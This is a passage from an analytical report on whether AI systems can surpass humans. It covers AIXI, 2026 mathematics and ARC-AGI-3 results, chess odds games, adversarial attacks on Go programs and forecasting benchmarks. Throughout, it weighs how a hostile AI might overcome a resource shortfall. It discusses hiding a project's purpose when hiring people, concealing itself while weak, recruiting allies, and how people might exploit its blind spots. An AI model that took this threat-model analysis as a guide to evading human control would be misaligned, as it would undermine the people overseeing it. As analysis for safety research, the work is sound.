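Here *E* is the set of all these environments, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its expected rewards in all computable environments, where each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight.

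The weights heavily favour simple environments. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. Raising the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.6 in the 3-bit environment therefore adds more than ten times as much to the score as raising it from 0 to 1 in the 10-bit environment. An agent could score higher than people overall and still be worse than they are at anything as complicated as running a hospital.

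Hutter's ideal agent AIXI is the one with the highest possible score:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

AIXI follows the choice rule from the beginning of this report, with a world model that includes every computable environment. Its prior gives each environment μ a weight of 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> before AIXI has observed anything. As it observes the world, it lowers the weight of environments that made its observations unlikely, and it chooses actions that do well on average across the rest.

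A much smaller example shows how such a broad learner can still do well. A predictor has 1,000 candidate rules for a series of yes-or-no events, and one of the rules is always right. It follows the majority of its remaining rules and drops any rule that makes a mistake. Each time the predictor is wrong, at least half of its remaining rules were wrong too and are dropped, so it can make at most nine mistakes. With a million candidates, it can make at most 19. A specialist that started with the right rule would make none, but these limits are small and hold however long the series runs.

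The example leaves out the difficulty of running every candidate rule. It also involves a predictor whose mistakes do no lasting damage, whereas an agent that acts may not survive its first mistake.

The first of these difficulties is insurmountable for AIXI because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and there is no general method for identifying them. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a chosen length and running time. But there are 2<sup>100</sup> programs of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen characters of text, so this version could never finish with programs of a useful size.

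AIXI's optimality also depends on its prior. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't determine which language to use. In one language, the shortest programs might describe worlds where anyone who opens a door loses all future reward. With this language, AIXI would never open a door, so it would never learn that doors are harmless. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly. They also showed that the right choice of language can give almost any policy a nearly perfect score.

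So no neutral scale puts AIXI at the top, and nobody could build it anyway. Goldfeder and colleagues are right to call this standard unachievable. But people don't meet it either, and an AI could surpass them in every field they care about while falling far short of AIXI.

### Mathematics in late 2026

The most striking results of 2026 are in mathematics. Within a few months, AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved many open problems, which djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, considers unprecedented in the history of science. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

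On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on about 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars.

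Only 21% of these results are counterexamples. A program can sometimes find a counterexample by testing enormous numbers of candidates, but this can't prove a statement about infinitely many cases, so the model must have had a good way to guide its search.

One of the October papers proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis places the important zeros of a certain function on a line in the middle of a strip, and nobody had excluded them from any band of fixed width along the strip's edges. The model excluded them from a quarter of the strip's width. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, remarked that nobody had imagined anyone proving this without proving the full hypothesis. Yet according to the paper, its contribution was to make two existing methods work together. The result fits the earlier argument about plans that people fail to foresee,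 although the model needed no facts that were unavailable to mathematicians.

Some of the ideas also carried over from one part of mathematics to another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes his trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. The model used this trick, along with two papers that relied on it, to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart".

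Well-known problems set an unusually strong human baseline, because an AI that solves one has succeeded where every mathematician who tried had failed, often over decades. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's results include proofs for 90 of the problems that AI systems rank as the top 500 in mathematics. Those 90 are better evidence of superhuman ability than the full list of 372, because some of the less prominent problems may have attracted little effort. Kelly asked in 2017 why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum, and in mathematics, at least, it wasn't. The Riemann proof is less informative about AI working alone, because Alpöge, a mathematician, took part in the work.

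Mathematics also suits AI especially well because a program can grade the work. OpenAI supplied complete proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, for 42% of its October results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects some once people or AI models understand and apply the new ideas.

### Unfamiliar games

A system trained on most of the world's writing might do well in many fields because it has already seen something similar in each. In *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues argued that AI reasoning was still limited by what the models' knowledge covered. Their ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that are new to the system and require little background knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying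 things.

When ARC Prize (2026) launched the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle test in March, it reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI models. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and finished a Pokémon game, but it did badly on these puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the failure to memory. The scores tripled when the software around the model kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

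In September a newer model scored much higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in a set-up that preserves its reasoning between moves. The model built a world model of each unfamiliar game by writing down its mechanics as logical rules, and it invented a shorthand for planning its moves. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, though this doesn't show that it can beat the best players.

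The gap between set-ups persisted in December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the following scores:

| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard set-up, 81.2%. That set-up is useful for comparing models with each other on equal terms. Preserving the models' reasoning between moves seems fairer for a comparison with people, since human players remember their earlier thoughts. By this standard, the best models went from almost complete failure to human level in about six months.

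The skill isn't confined to the largest companies' models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built from a freely available model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor with no internet connection. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It is a coding agent that tests guesses about a game with short bursts of moves and saves the confirmed rules in files. It wasn't trained on the test games, so it had to learn each one by playing. Frieder attributes the result to many small design choices rather than any single one.

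These games are still a narrow test of adaptability. They are small, actions in them have no irreversible effects outside the game, and their publishers have released examples that developers can use for practice. But they do show that current models can learn some unfamiliar things without already knowing facts about them. This is one of the abilities that people who call AI narrow have most often found missing.

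### Physical work and other weaknesses

Physical work was one of AI's clearest weaknesses at the start of 2026. LeCun said in Davos in January that AI systems could pass the bar exam and write code, but that the industry still had no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves everywhere. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that LeCun blames the reliance on language models. LeCun thinks that language is easy compared with the physical world, and that models trained on text alone can't predict the results of their actions.

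ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against the last part of this claim, because models did learn to predict the results of their actions in new games. But a game has a few objects and exact rules, while a wet towel can fold in countless ways. Physical practice is also slower. A program can play a game thousands of times in an hour and restart it at any point, but a robot that drops a glass has to clean up the pieces. We can't tell from the results in mathematics how soon these difficulties will be overcome.

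Hassabis also told audiences in Davos that AI was "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, which he defines as having all the cognitive abilities that people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. He said AI still lacked the ability to learn from a few examples, continuous learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He added that thinking of an important new conjecture is much harder than proving someone else's.

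Several items on this list look different after the results of the following months. Models can now learn a game from a few attempts, and the proofs leave little doubt about their reasoning in mathematics. Continuous learning is still awkward. Frieder's agent keeps what it learns about a game in files, while the network itself stays the same from one game to the next. The 2026 proofs also mostly settled questions that people had asked. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth test in early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas, which suggests that its designers expect models to do worse there. (Later sections cover forecasting and long tasks in business and software.)

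### Whether the unevenness is shrinking

An AI's abilities can become more uneven even as it gets closer to human level in its weak fields. If trained people score 50 in every field, and an AI improves from 40 to 90 in mathematics and from 5 to 20 in housework, its shortfall in housework drops from 45 to 30, but the gap between its two scores doubles from 35 to 70. Something like this seems to have happened in 2026, when models moved far ahead of people in mathematics and caught up in puzzle games but made no comparable leap in physical work.

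A series of solved tests can't show that few weaknesses remain, because designers choose tasks that people find easy and current models find hard. When models solve one test, the designers look for another such task. In the ARC series, people have so far been able to find new weaknesses, but a known weakness can disappear quickly. The best score on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in one year of competition, so models may soon solve each new test too.

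It is harder to tell whether improvement in one field causes improvement in others, though there are some signs that it does. The same few models now prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games. Frieder's successful game player runs on software for coding agents, and Sauer's trick proved useful well outside the field where he invented it. ARC Prize's organisers believe that the mathematical proofs and the game results draw on the same skills, which they list as finding a goal, planning, memory and exploration.

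But developers were training their models on all of these kinds of task, or could have been, so the models may have improved in each field mainly because they were trained in it. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to keep a whole field out of a model's training and then see whether the model improved at it anyway. Tests built from new games approximate this experiment, and the results suggest that some ability carries over. They can't show how far, because a new puzzle game resembles other puzzle games more than it resembles nursing or diplomacy.

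Whether one system can exceed humans in every field matters less for some goals, because an AI can sometimes get around a weakness. Suppose a project needs five different abilities and fails if any is missing. People with an 80% chance of managing each part succeed 33% of the time. An AI with a 99% chance on four parts and 20% on the fifth, such as delicate work by hand, succeeds only 19% of the time, so it does worse than people despite being much better at four of the five parts. If it hires a person for the fifth part, its chance rises to 77%. An ordinary business could easily hire someone, but an AI pursuing a goal that people would oppose could do so only by hiding the purpose of the work or finding someone who didn't care.

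## Chess and Go: when stronger play overcomes a handicap, and when it fails

An AI pursuing a goal that people opposed would probably start with far less money, equipment and help than they have. It is hard to measure how much of this shortage better planning can make up for in business or war, but easy in chess, because the stronger player can start without some of its pieces. Chess players call this playing at odds. A program that gives queen odds starts without its queen, while its opponent has a full set.

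By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A full set without the king adds up to 39.

### The Elo rating

Chess players measure skill with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A player's rating goes up after better results than the ratings predicted and down after worse ones. If players A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the share of the points that A should score, counting a draw as half a point, is

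$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

For example, a player rated 2000 should score 76% against one rated 1800. The formula also works in reverse, so someone who scores 76% against players rated 1800 is performing like a 2000-rated player. An international master is typically rated about 2400 and a grandmaster at least 2500.

### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes an experiment from 2023. titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14, a chess program rated about 3549. With equal material, the formula gives the amateur about one point in 1.3 million games. The last column of the table shows the rating that a player without extra material would need, by the same formula, to match titotal's results.

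| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | titotal's win rate | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | about 90% | 3,930 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 50% | 3,550 |
| Rook | about 50 | about 2% | 2,870 |

These samples are small. Two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 7% to 93%, and the figure for the rook comes from a single win. But nine wins out of ten with an extra queen are too many to explain by luck.

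titotal's method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. If both sides give up *x* points of material, the ratio between them becomes

$$\frac{39-x}{30-x}$$

At the start, titotal had 30% more material than Stockfish. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, titotal had 27 points to Stockfish's 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

An extra rook helped much less than two extra bishops, although the bishops are worth only one point more by the usual count. A rook starts in the corner and rarely does much until late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish without a handicap, and had usually lost most of the advantage by the time the rook could move freely.

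It also takes skill to use a material advantage. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by accident.

titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity's position with that of an amateur facing a grandmaster. On that view there is no point in discussing the details, because the amateur will lose. titotal concludes that there will always be some imbalance of resources too large for any intelligence to overcome, and that people might have such an advantage over a hostile AI if they discovered it early. A less intelligent AI that cooperated with people might also defeat a much more intelligent one. titotal doesn't claim to know what would correspond to a queen in such a conflict.

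The experiment is flawed because Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. A player without a queen will lose to such an opponent whatever it does, so Stockfish picks moves that keep its position from getting worse and passes up traps that a perfect player would see through. titotal noticed part of this at the time and suggested that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by choosing positions that an amateur would find difficult.

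### Leela's results with missing pieces

Volunteers have since built versions of Leela, the self-taught program from the centaur simulation, specifically for odds games. These versions have had far better results than Stockfish. The table shows two sets of rook-odds games from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*.

| Human's thinking time | Opponents' average rating | Leela's wins | Draws | Losses | Leela's performance |
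|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move | 2166 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 2714 | 39 | 11 | 9 | 2909 |

The first row comes from a match in November 2025 against players at a chess club in Jerusalem. Leela played without a rook, against up to twelve people at once, on a single home computer. It scored 22 of the 31 points, or 71%, which by the Elo formula puts it 155 points above its opponents. The organisers paid prizes for wins and draws so that people would play seriously. Many of the players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings, in which case the figure of 2321 is too low.

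The second row covers blitz (fast) games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The grandmasters started with an extra rook but still lost four times as often as they won. These games are weaker evidence because the grandmasters played online with no prize at stake.

Playing without a queen is a much bigger handicap. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, reports a survey of blitz games in which Leela had no queen. To break even, people needed a rating of 2767 on the chess site Lichess when Leela moved first, and 2607 when it moved second. Lichess ratings run higher than official ones, so this is roughly the level of an international master. titotal's Lichess blitz rating was 1200, and the rating formula predicts that a player at that level would score about one point in 8,000 games against Leela. Yet titotal easily beat Stockfish when it had no queen, though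 not necessarily in blitz games.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, March 2026) describes a challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. The project offered 300 dollars to the first titled player who could come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. After the first 300 games Leela had scored over 86% against strong players, so the organisers added one second per move to the usual three minutes. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed, and only one of them, Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead. Xiong, whose official blitz rating is over 2700, finished 20–14 up after losing more games than he won on his first day.

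In a second challenge, Leela started without its two knights. The prize would go to the first player to be ahead overall with at least ten wins, and Kaufman expected that winning it would again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

Public records of casual games probably exaggerate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of Lichess games at many different handicaps, suggests two reasons: people who start winning tend to move on while those who are losing keep trying, and people copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. The prize games avoid the first problem better than the second.

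### Opponent modelling

Leela's odds versions rely on opponent modelling, which means choosing actions by predicting how a particular, fallible opponent will respond. Let *V*(*a*, *b*) be the program's chance of winning if it makes move *a* and the opponent replies with *b*, and let *p*(*b* | *a*) be the probability of that reply. A program that assumes a perfect opponent and one that models its opponent choose their moves by different rules:

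$$\max_a \min_b V(a,b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_a \sum_b p(b \mid a)\,V(a,b)$$

Suppose a chess program playing without its queen can make a quiet move or set a trap. The quiet move gives it a 5% chance of winning whatever the reply. The trap loses at once if the opponent finds the one correct reply, and otherwise leads to an even game, which the program has a 50% chance of winning. The first rule assumes a perfect opponent, who would always find the reply, so it selects the quiet move. If the actual opponent finds the reply 70% of the time, the trap wins 0.3 × 0.5, or 15% of games, so the second rule selects the trap. The second rule is the choice rule from the beginning of this report, with the opponent's mistakes included in the world model.

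Leela had to learn which mistakes people make. Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the developers train the odds versions on 100,000 to 500,000 games between a Leela network and networks that imitate human players, such as Maia. Leela always starts these games with fewer pieces, so it learns how to play against people from a disadvantage and how people play with an advantage.

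Earlier attempts used ordinary Leela networks, trained only on games that began with all the pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that these networks played worse the more pieces were missing. Without its bishops, for example, Leela neglected weaknesses among its pawns as if the bishops were still there to cover them. Leela had a poor world model of these unusual starting positions, even though it was superhuman from the normal one.

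Ordinary search undoes some of the benefit of a good network. The longer it runs, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies, so the opponent it models becomes stronger. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) avoids this by freezing the mix of replies after a set number of visits to a position. The program keeps searching for its own best moves while still expecting human mistakes. The table shows how often each method won against a fixed opponent at queen odds.

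| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The program played worse with 25 times as much computing when it used ordinary search. When it used a more realistic model of its opponent, the same increase raised its win rate from a little over half to four in five. The main argument's fourth premise depends on the benefit of searching more, but more search can fail to help if the world model is wrong about the other player.

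### Complicated positions and thinking time

Leela has to keep the position complicated until its opponent makes a serious mistake. A forum user in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* says it chooses the trickiest move over the strongest and avoids trades wherever possible. Most of its wins in Jerusalem came from deep complications that a master could usually have worked out with enough time. Nobody beat it there with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess using Stockfish, and some players lost with 90–92%.

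Suppose a person has a 3% chance of a serious mistake on each complicated move. Over 40 such moves, they have a 70% chance of making at least one. If trades end the complications after 20 moves, the chance drops to 46%. If more thinking time instead reduces the risk per move to 1%, the chance over all 40 moves is 33%.

Time had a large effect. Leela's performance at rook odds was about 600 points higher in blitz than in the long games, while the usual difference in quality between the two speeds is about 500 points, according to Leela Chess Zero. Some of the 600-point gap may come from the underrated teenagers in Jerusalem. Leela moved at blitz speed in both sets of games, so only its human opponents had extra time, which they used to check for traps and find ways to simplify into endings they could win.

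A beginner can beat a much stronger player that has few possible moves. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, beat Leela within about ten games when it played without its bishops and knights. Leela had only its king, queen, rooks and pawns, and after some trades it had so few possible moves that the commenter could check each one for danger. The same commenter expected to lose if Leela were missing a queen and a rook instead, a slightly larger handicap by the usual count, because it would have more pieces to make threats with. A skilled planner benefits from having more options, so limiting those options can matter more than taking away more material.

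### A two-stone handicap in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and by 2026 people thought that even the best player needed a handicap against a top program. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against the program KataGo with a two-stone handicap. This meant that Shin placed two stones before KataGo placed any (Lantz, *go lives*). KataGo also gave up nearly all the points that the second player normally receives as compensation.

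Shin lost the first game and won the other two. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turn. The handicap was worth about 17 points of territory. In the second game he chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, as trading pieces does in chess. He won that game by 4.5 points after 299 moves.

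The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 put Shin's chance of winning at 99% at the start of the third and deciding game (*AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). That figure must be for a player who makes almost no mistakes, since KataGo had won the first game with the same handicap. Shin won the third by 11.5 points in a territorial game without fierce fighting.

Three games are too few to show which side the conditions favoured, because Shin would win at least two of them half the time even if the two were evenly matched. But the series suggests that, given plenty of time, the best human is not much more than two stones weaker than a program that people can no longer beat on equal terms by ordinary good play. KataGo learns mainly by playing itself, so it has no model of human mistakes like the one in Leela's odds versions. A version trained against imitations of strong human players might overcome a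 larger handicap.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Shin beat KataGo by playing excellent Go, but a program that plays very badly can also beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to defeat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict the replies to its moves. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings strong enough for superhuman play, even though it loses to amateurs. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

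The attack uses the rule that a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the group, an error a human player would easily avoid. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker's win rate fell only to 72%. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer, and it also worked against other leading Go programs.

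Researchers have tried to repair the fault in several ways. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against each repaired program, with these results when the program searched 65,536 positions per move:

| Repair | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made examples of the trap | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
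| A different type of neural network | 78% |

KataGo's developer made the first repair, which completely stopped the original attacker. Slightly different rings still worked, although people find them no harder to deal with. One new attacker also found an unrelated fault, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and loses a large area as a result. The network in the third repair learned by playing itself, as KataGo does, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program trained only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

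The repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds of training, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The newest KataGo network in the study dates from May 2024, and later ones may be more resistant.

These attacks show that a system can be far better than people on average and still make errors that a beginner would avoid. The same may be true of systems that plan in the real world, and people might defeat one by finding such an error. But the researchers could play against a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked. People facing a hostile AI would need similar access to a copy, and enough time to study it before the AI changed.

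In both the attacks on KataGo and Leela's wins at queen odds, a player that should have lost won by learning where one particular opponent goes wrong. People and AIs could do this to each other, so the advantage goes to whichever side understands the other better.

### From board games to the open world

The most general finding is that no fixed amount of extra material makes up for a given gap in skill. An extra queen was enough for an amateur against Stockfish, but not for many masters against Leela. The queen's value depended on how well the program modelled its opponents, how complicated the position was and how long people had to think. Real conflicts also involve these factors, but they lack several features of the games.

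Neither player can bring in new pieces, except by getting a pawn to the far end of the board. An AI with few resources could earn money, rent computers or invent something, and its position could then improve in a way that Leela's can't. People could use the time to build up their own defences. (A later section considers how resources affect how powerful an AI would need to be.)

Both players also see the whole board. titotal knew from the first move that there was an opponent, that the opponent had no queen, and that trading pieces was therefore a good idea. A commenter on the experiment objects that an AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest, and that detecting deception is also a contest of intelligence. This weakens titotal's conclusion, which assumes that people discover the AI early. The objection doesn't apply to an AI that people are already watching, or to one that makes a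 glaring mistake while hiding.

Players in these games have no allies either. titotal thinks defections and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side, since a persuasive AI could recruit people. But Leela's opponents also had to play without computer help, and organisers would have refused the prize to anyone they suspected of using it. Even weak players with an extra queen would almost certainly have won if Stockfish had chosen their moves, because it would have avoided Leela's traps. People with trustworthy AI advisers would be in a much better position than the masters who lost to Leela.

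Leela could also practise without risk. By December 2025 its odds versions had played over a million games on Lichess, on top of their training games. Nobody has a simulation of governments or armies that is as accurate as Maia is for chess players, so an AI trying to take power couldn't practise in the same way.

Finally, chess players take turns. However fast Leela calculates, it has to wait while its opponent thinks, which is why long games helped the people in Jerusalem so much. Outside a game, a fast system has to wait only if people have arranged that beforehand.

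## Forecasting and persuasion: whether there is room above the best humans

Unlike a chess player, who can see the whole board, someone planning in the open world has to predict events and usually needs other people's cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were roughly level with human professionals. A meaningful AI lead would contradict the prediction, so the main question about forecasting is now how much higher anyone could score.

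### The Brier score and irreducible uncertainty

The Brier score is the square of the difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster says three candidates in separate races have an 80%, 60% and 10% chance of winning, and only the first wins. The scores are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, which average about 0.14. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

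Suppose the information available gives an event a probability *q*, and a forecaster says *p*. With *o* for the outcome, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-o)^2\right] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 50% expects a score of 0.25, one who says 60% expects 0.22, and one who says 70%, the best possible answer, expects 0.21. Differences between good forecasters' scores therefore look small even when one of them has removed most of the avoidable error.

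The limit depends on what counts as available information, and some uncertainty looks irreducible only because nobody had time to do the reading. If a local poll could divide these 70% candidates into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and one with a 50% chance, the best possible average score would fall from 0.21 to 0.17. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an AI agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, the company that built the agent, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

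### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs an ongoing test called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms.

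The test converts a Brier score *B*, adjusted for how hard the questions were, into an index:

$$100\,(1-\sqrt{B})$$

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports forecasting scores on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special preparation just over 61. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't would score 68.9, which is well above guessing but far from perfect.

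The claim of parity comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Those results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a real human lead that there is too little data to confirm.

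Cassi's system was also the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these a better test of human-like skill, because many concern one-off events that call for judgement. A program can do well on dataset questions by looking up how often similar things have happened. In a preliminary ranking, 17 AI entries were already ahead of the superforecasters on those questions.

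The human scores date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The AI systems have been answering different questions since. The adjustment for difficulty is meant to make the scores comparable, but the institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In October, Harford wrote that it was still gathering new human forecasts, so the parity claim still relied on the 2024 round.

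### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim. It has an obvious interest in doing so, but some of its objections are strong. Its *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the institute's announcement, points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives, and earlier randomised trials found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the participants had little time for a large number of questions. About eight people answered each question, while even a basic job for a client uses 16 or more.

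Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained humans, "particularly teams", so an AI that ties with hurried individuals hasn't yet matched the opponents they named.

Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. The company's clients ask about new geopolitical situations where data are scarce, but the benchmark's market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system can answer many questions like these from databases. The test also leaves out the work of deciding what to ask. Good Judgment found language models poor at this. In its trials, they assumed data existed when none did and wrote questions that nobody could have settled clearly.

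Another objection is that an AI can do well by repeating what the crowd thinks. ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price for each market question. An older model, GPT-4.5, submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions, and the correlation between its forecasts and the prices was 0.994. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. The system's explanations listed market prices as a main source.

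### Few forecasters beat the price

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measured how much forecasters add beyond the market price. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests, needed because a few entries out of hundreds will beat any standard by luck.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. If either had been the only entry tested, its lead over the market would have been statistically significant. Others had singled out both before Dominus did the analysis, so these results are better evidence than the best two of 527 would usually be.

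Dominus's main comparison is slightly harsh on entrants because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The price entrants saw was ten days older and a little less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077. But submitting that older price would have earned an index of about 70.9 on market questions, and three-quarters of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

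ForecastBench also runs its own simple AI entries on the same questions with and without the market price. They score 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and 51.5 is barely better than answering 50% every time. So nearly all of these simple entries' accuracy on market questions came from the people who traded in the markets. An AI planning something in secret, or something that nobody has thought of, would have no market price to use.

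Superforecasters can still sometimes beat a large market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.086 for them and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket in 16 races, assuming the Democrat won Alaska, which was still undecided. But one correct guess, that Democrats would do well, could explain most of their lead. In Iowa the superforecasters gave the Democratic winner 52% and Polymarket gave him 43%, and that race alone accounts for about two-fifths of the gap. They were also more confident than the market about the Democrats who won Ohio, Michigan and Kansas.

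### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus collects new human forecasts every season, which avoids the problem of the old baseline. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 contest. Ten professionals, chosen for their records on the site, had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The AI systems, or bots, had an hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had said. The questions covered subjects such as elections, company news and fuel prices, and 99 of them counted towards the result.

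Metaculus combined the ten best bots into a team. It chose them by their results on 198 other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team by being lucky on the questions that counted. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability *b* and the humans gave it *h*, the bots' score was

$$100\,\ln\frac{b}{h}$$

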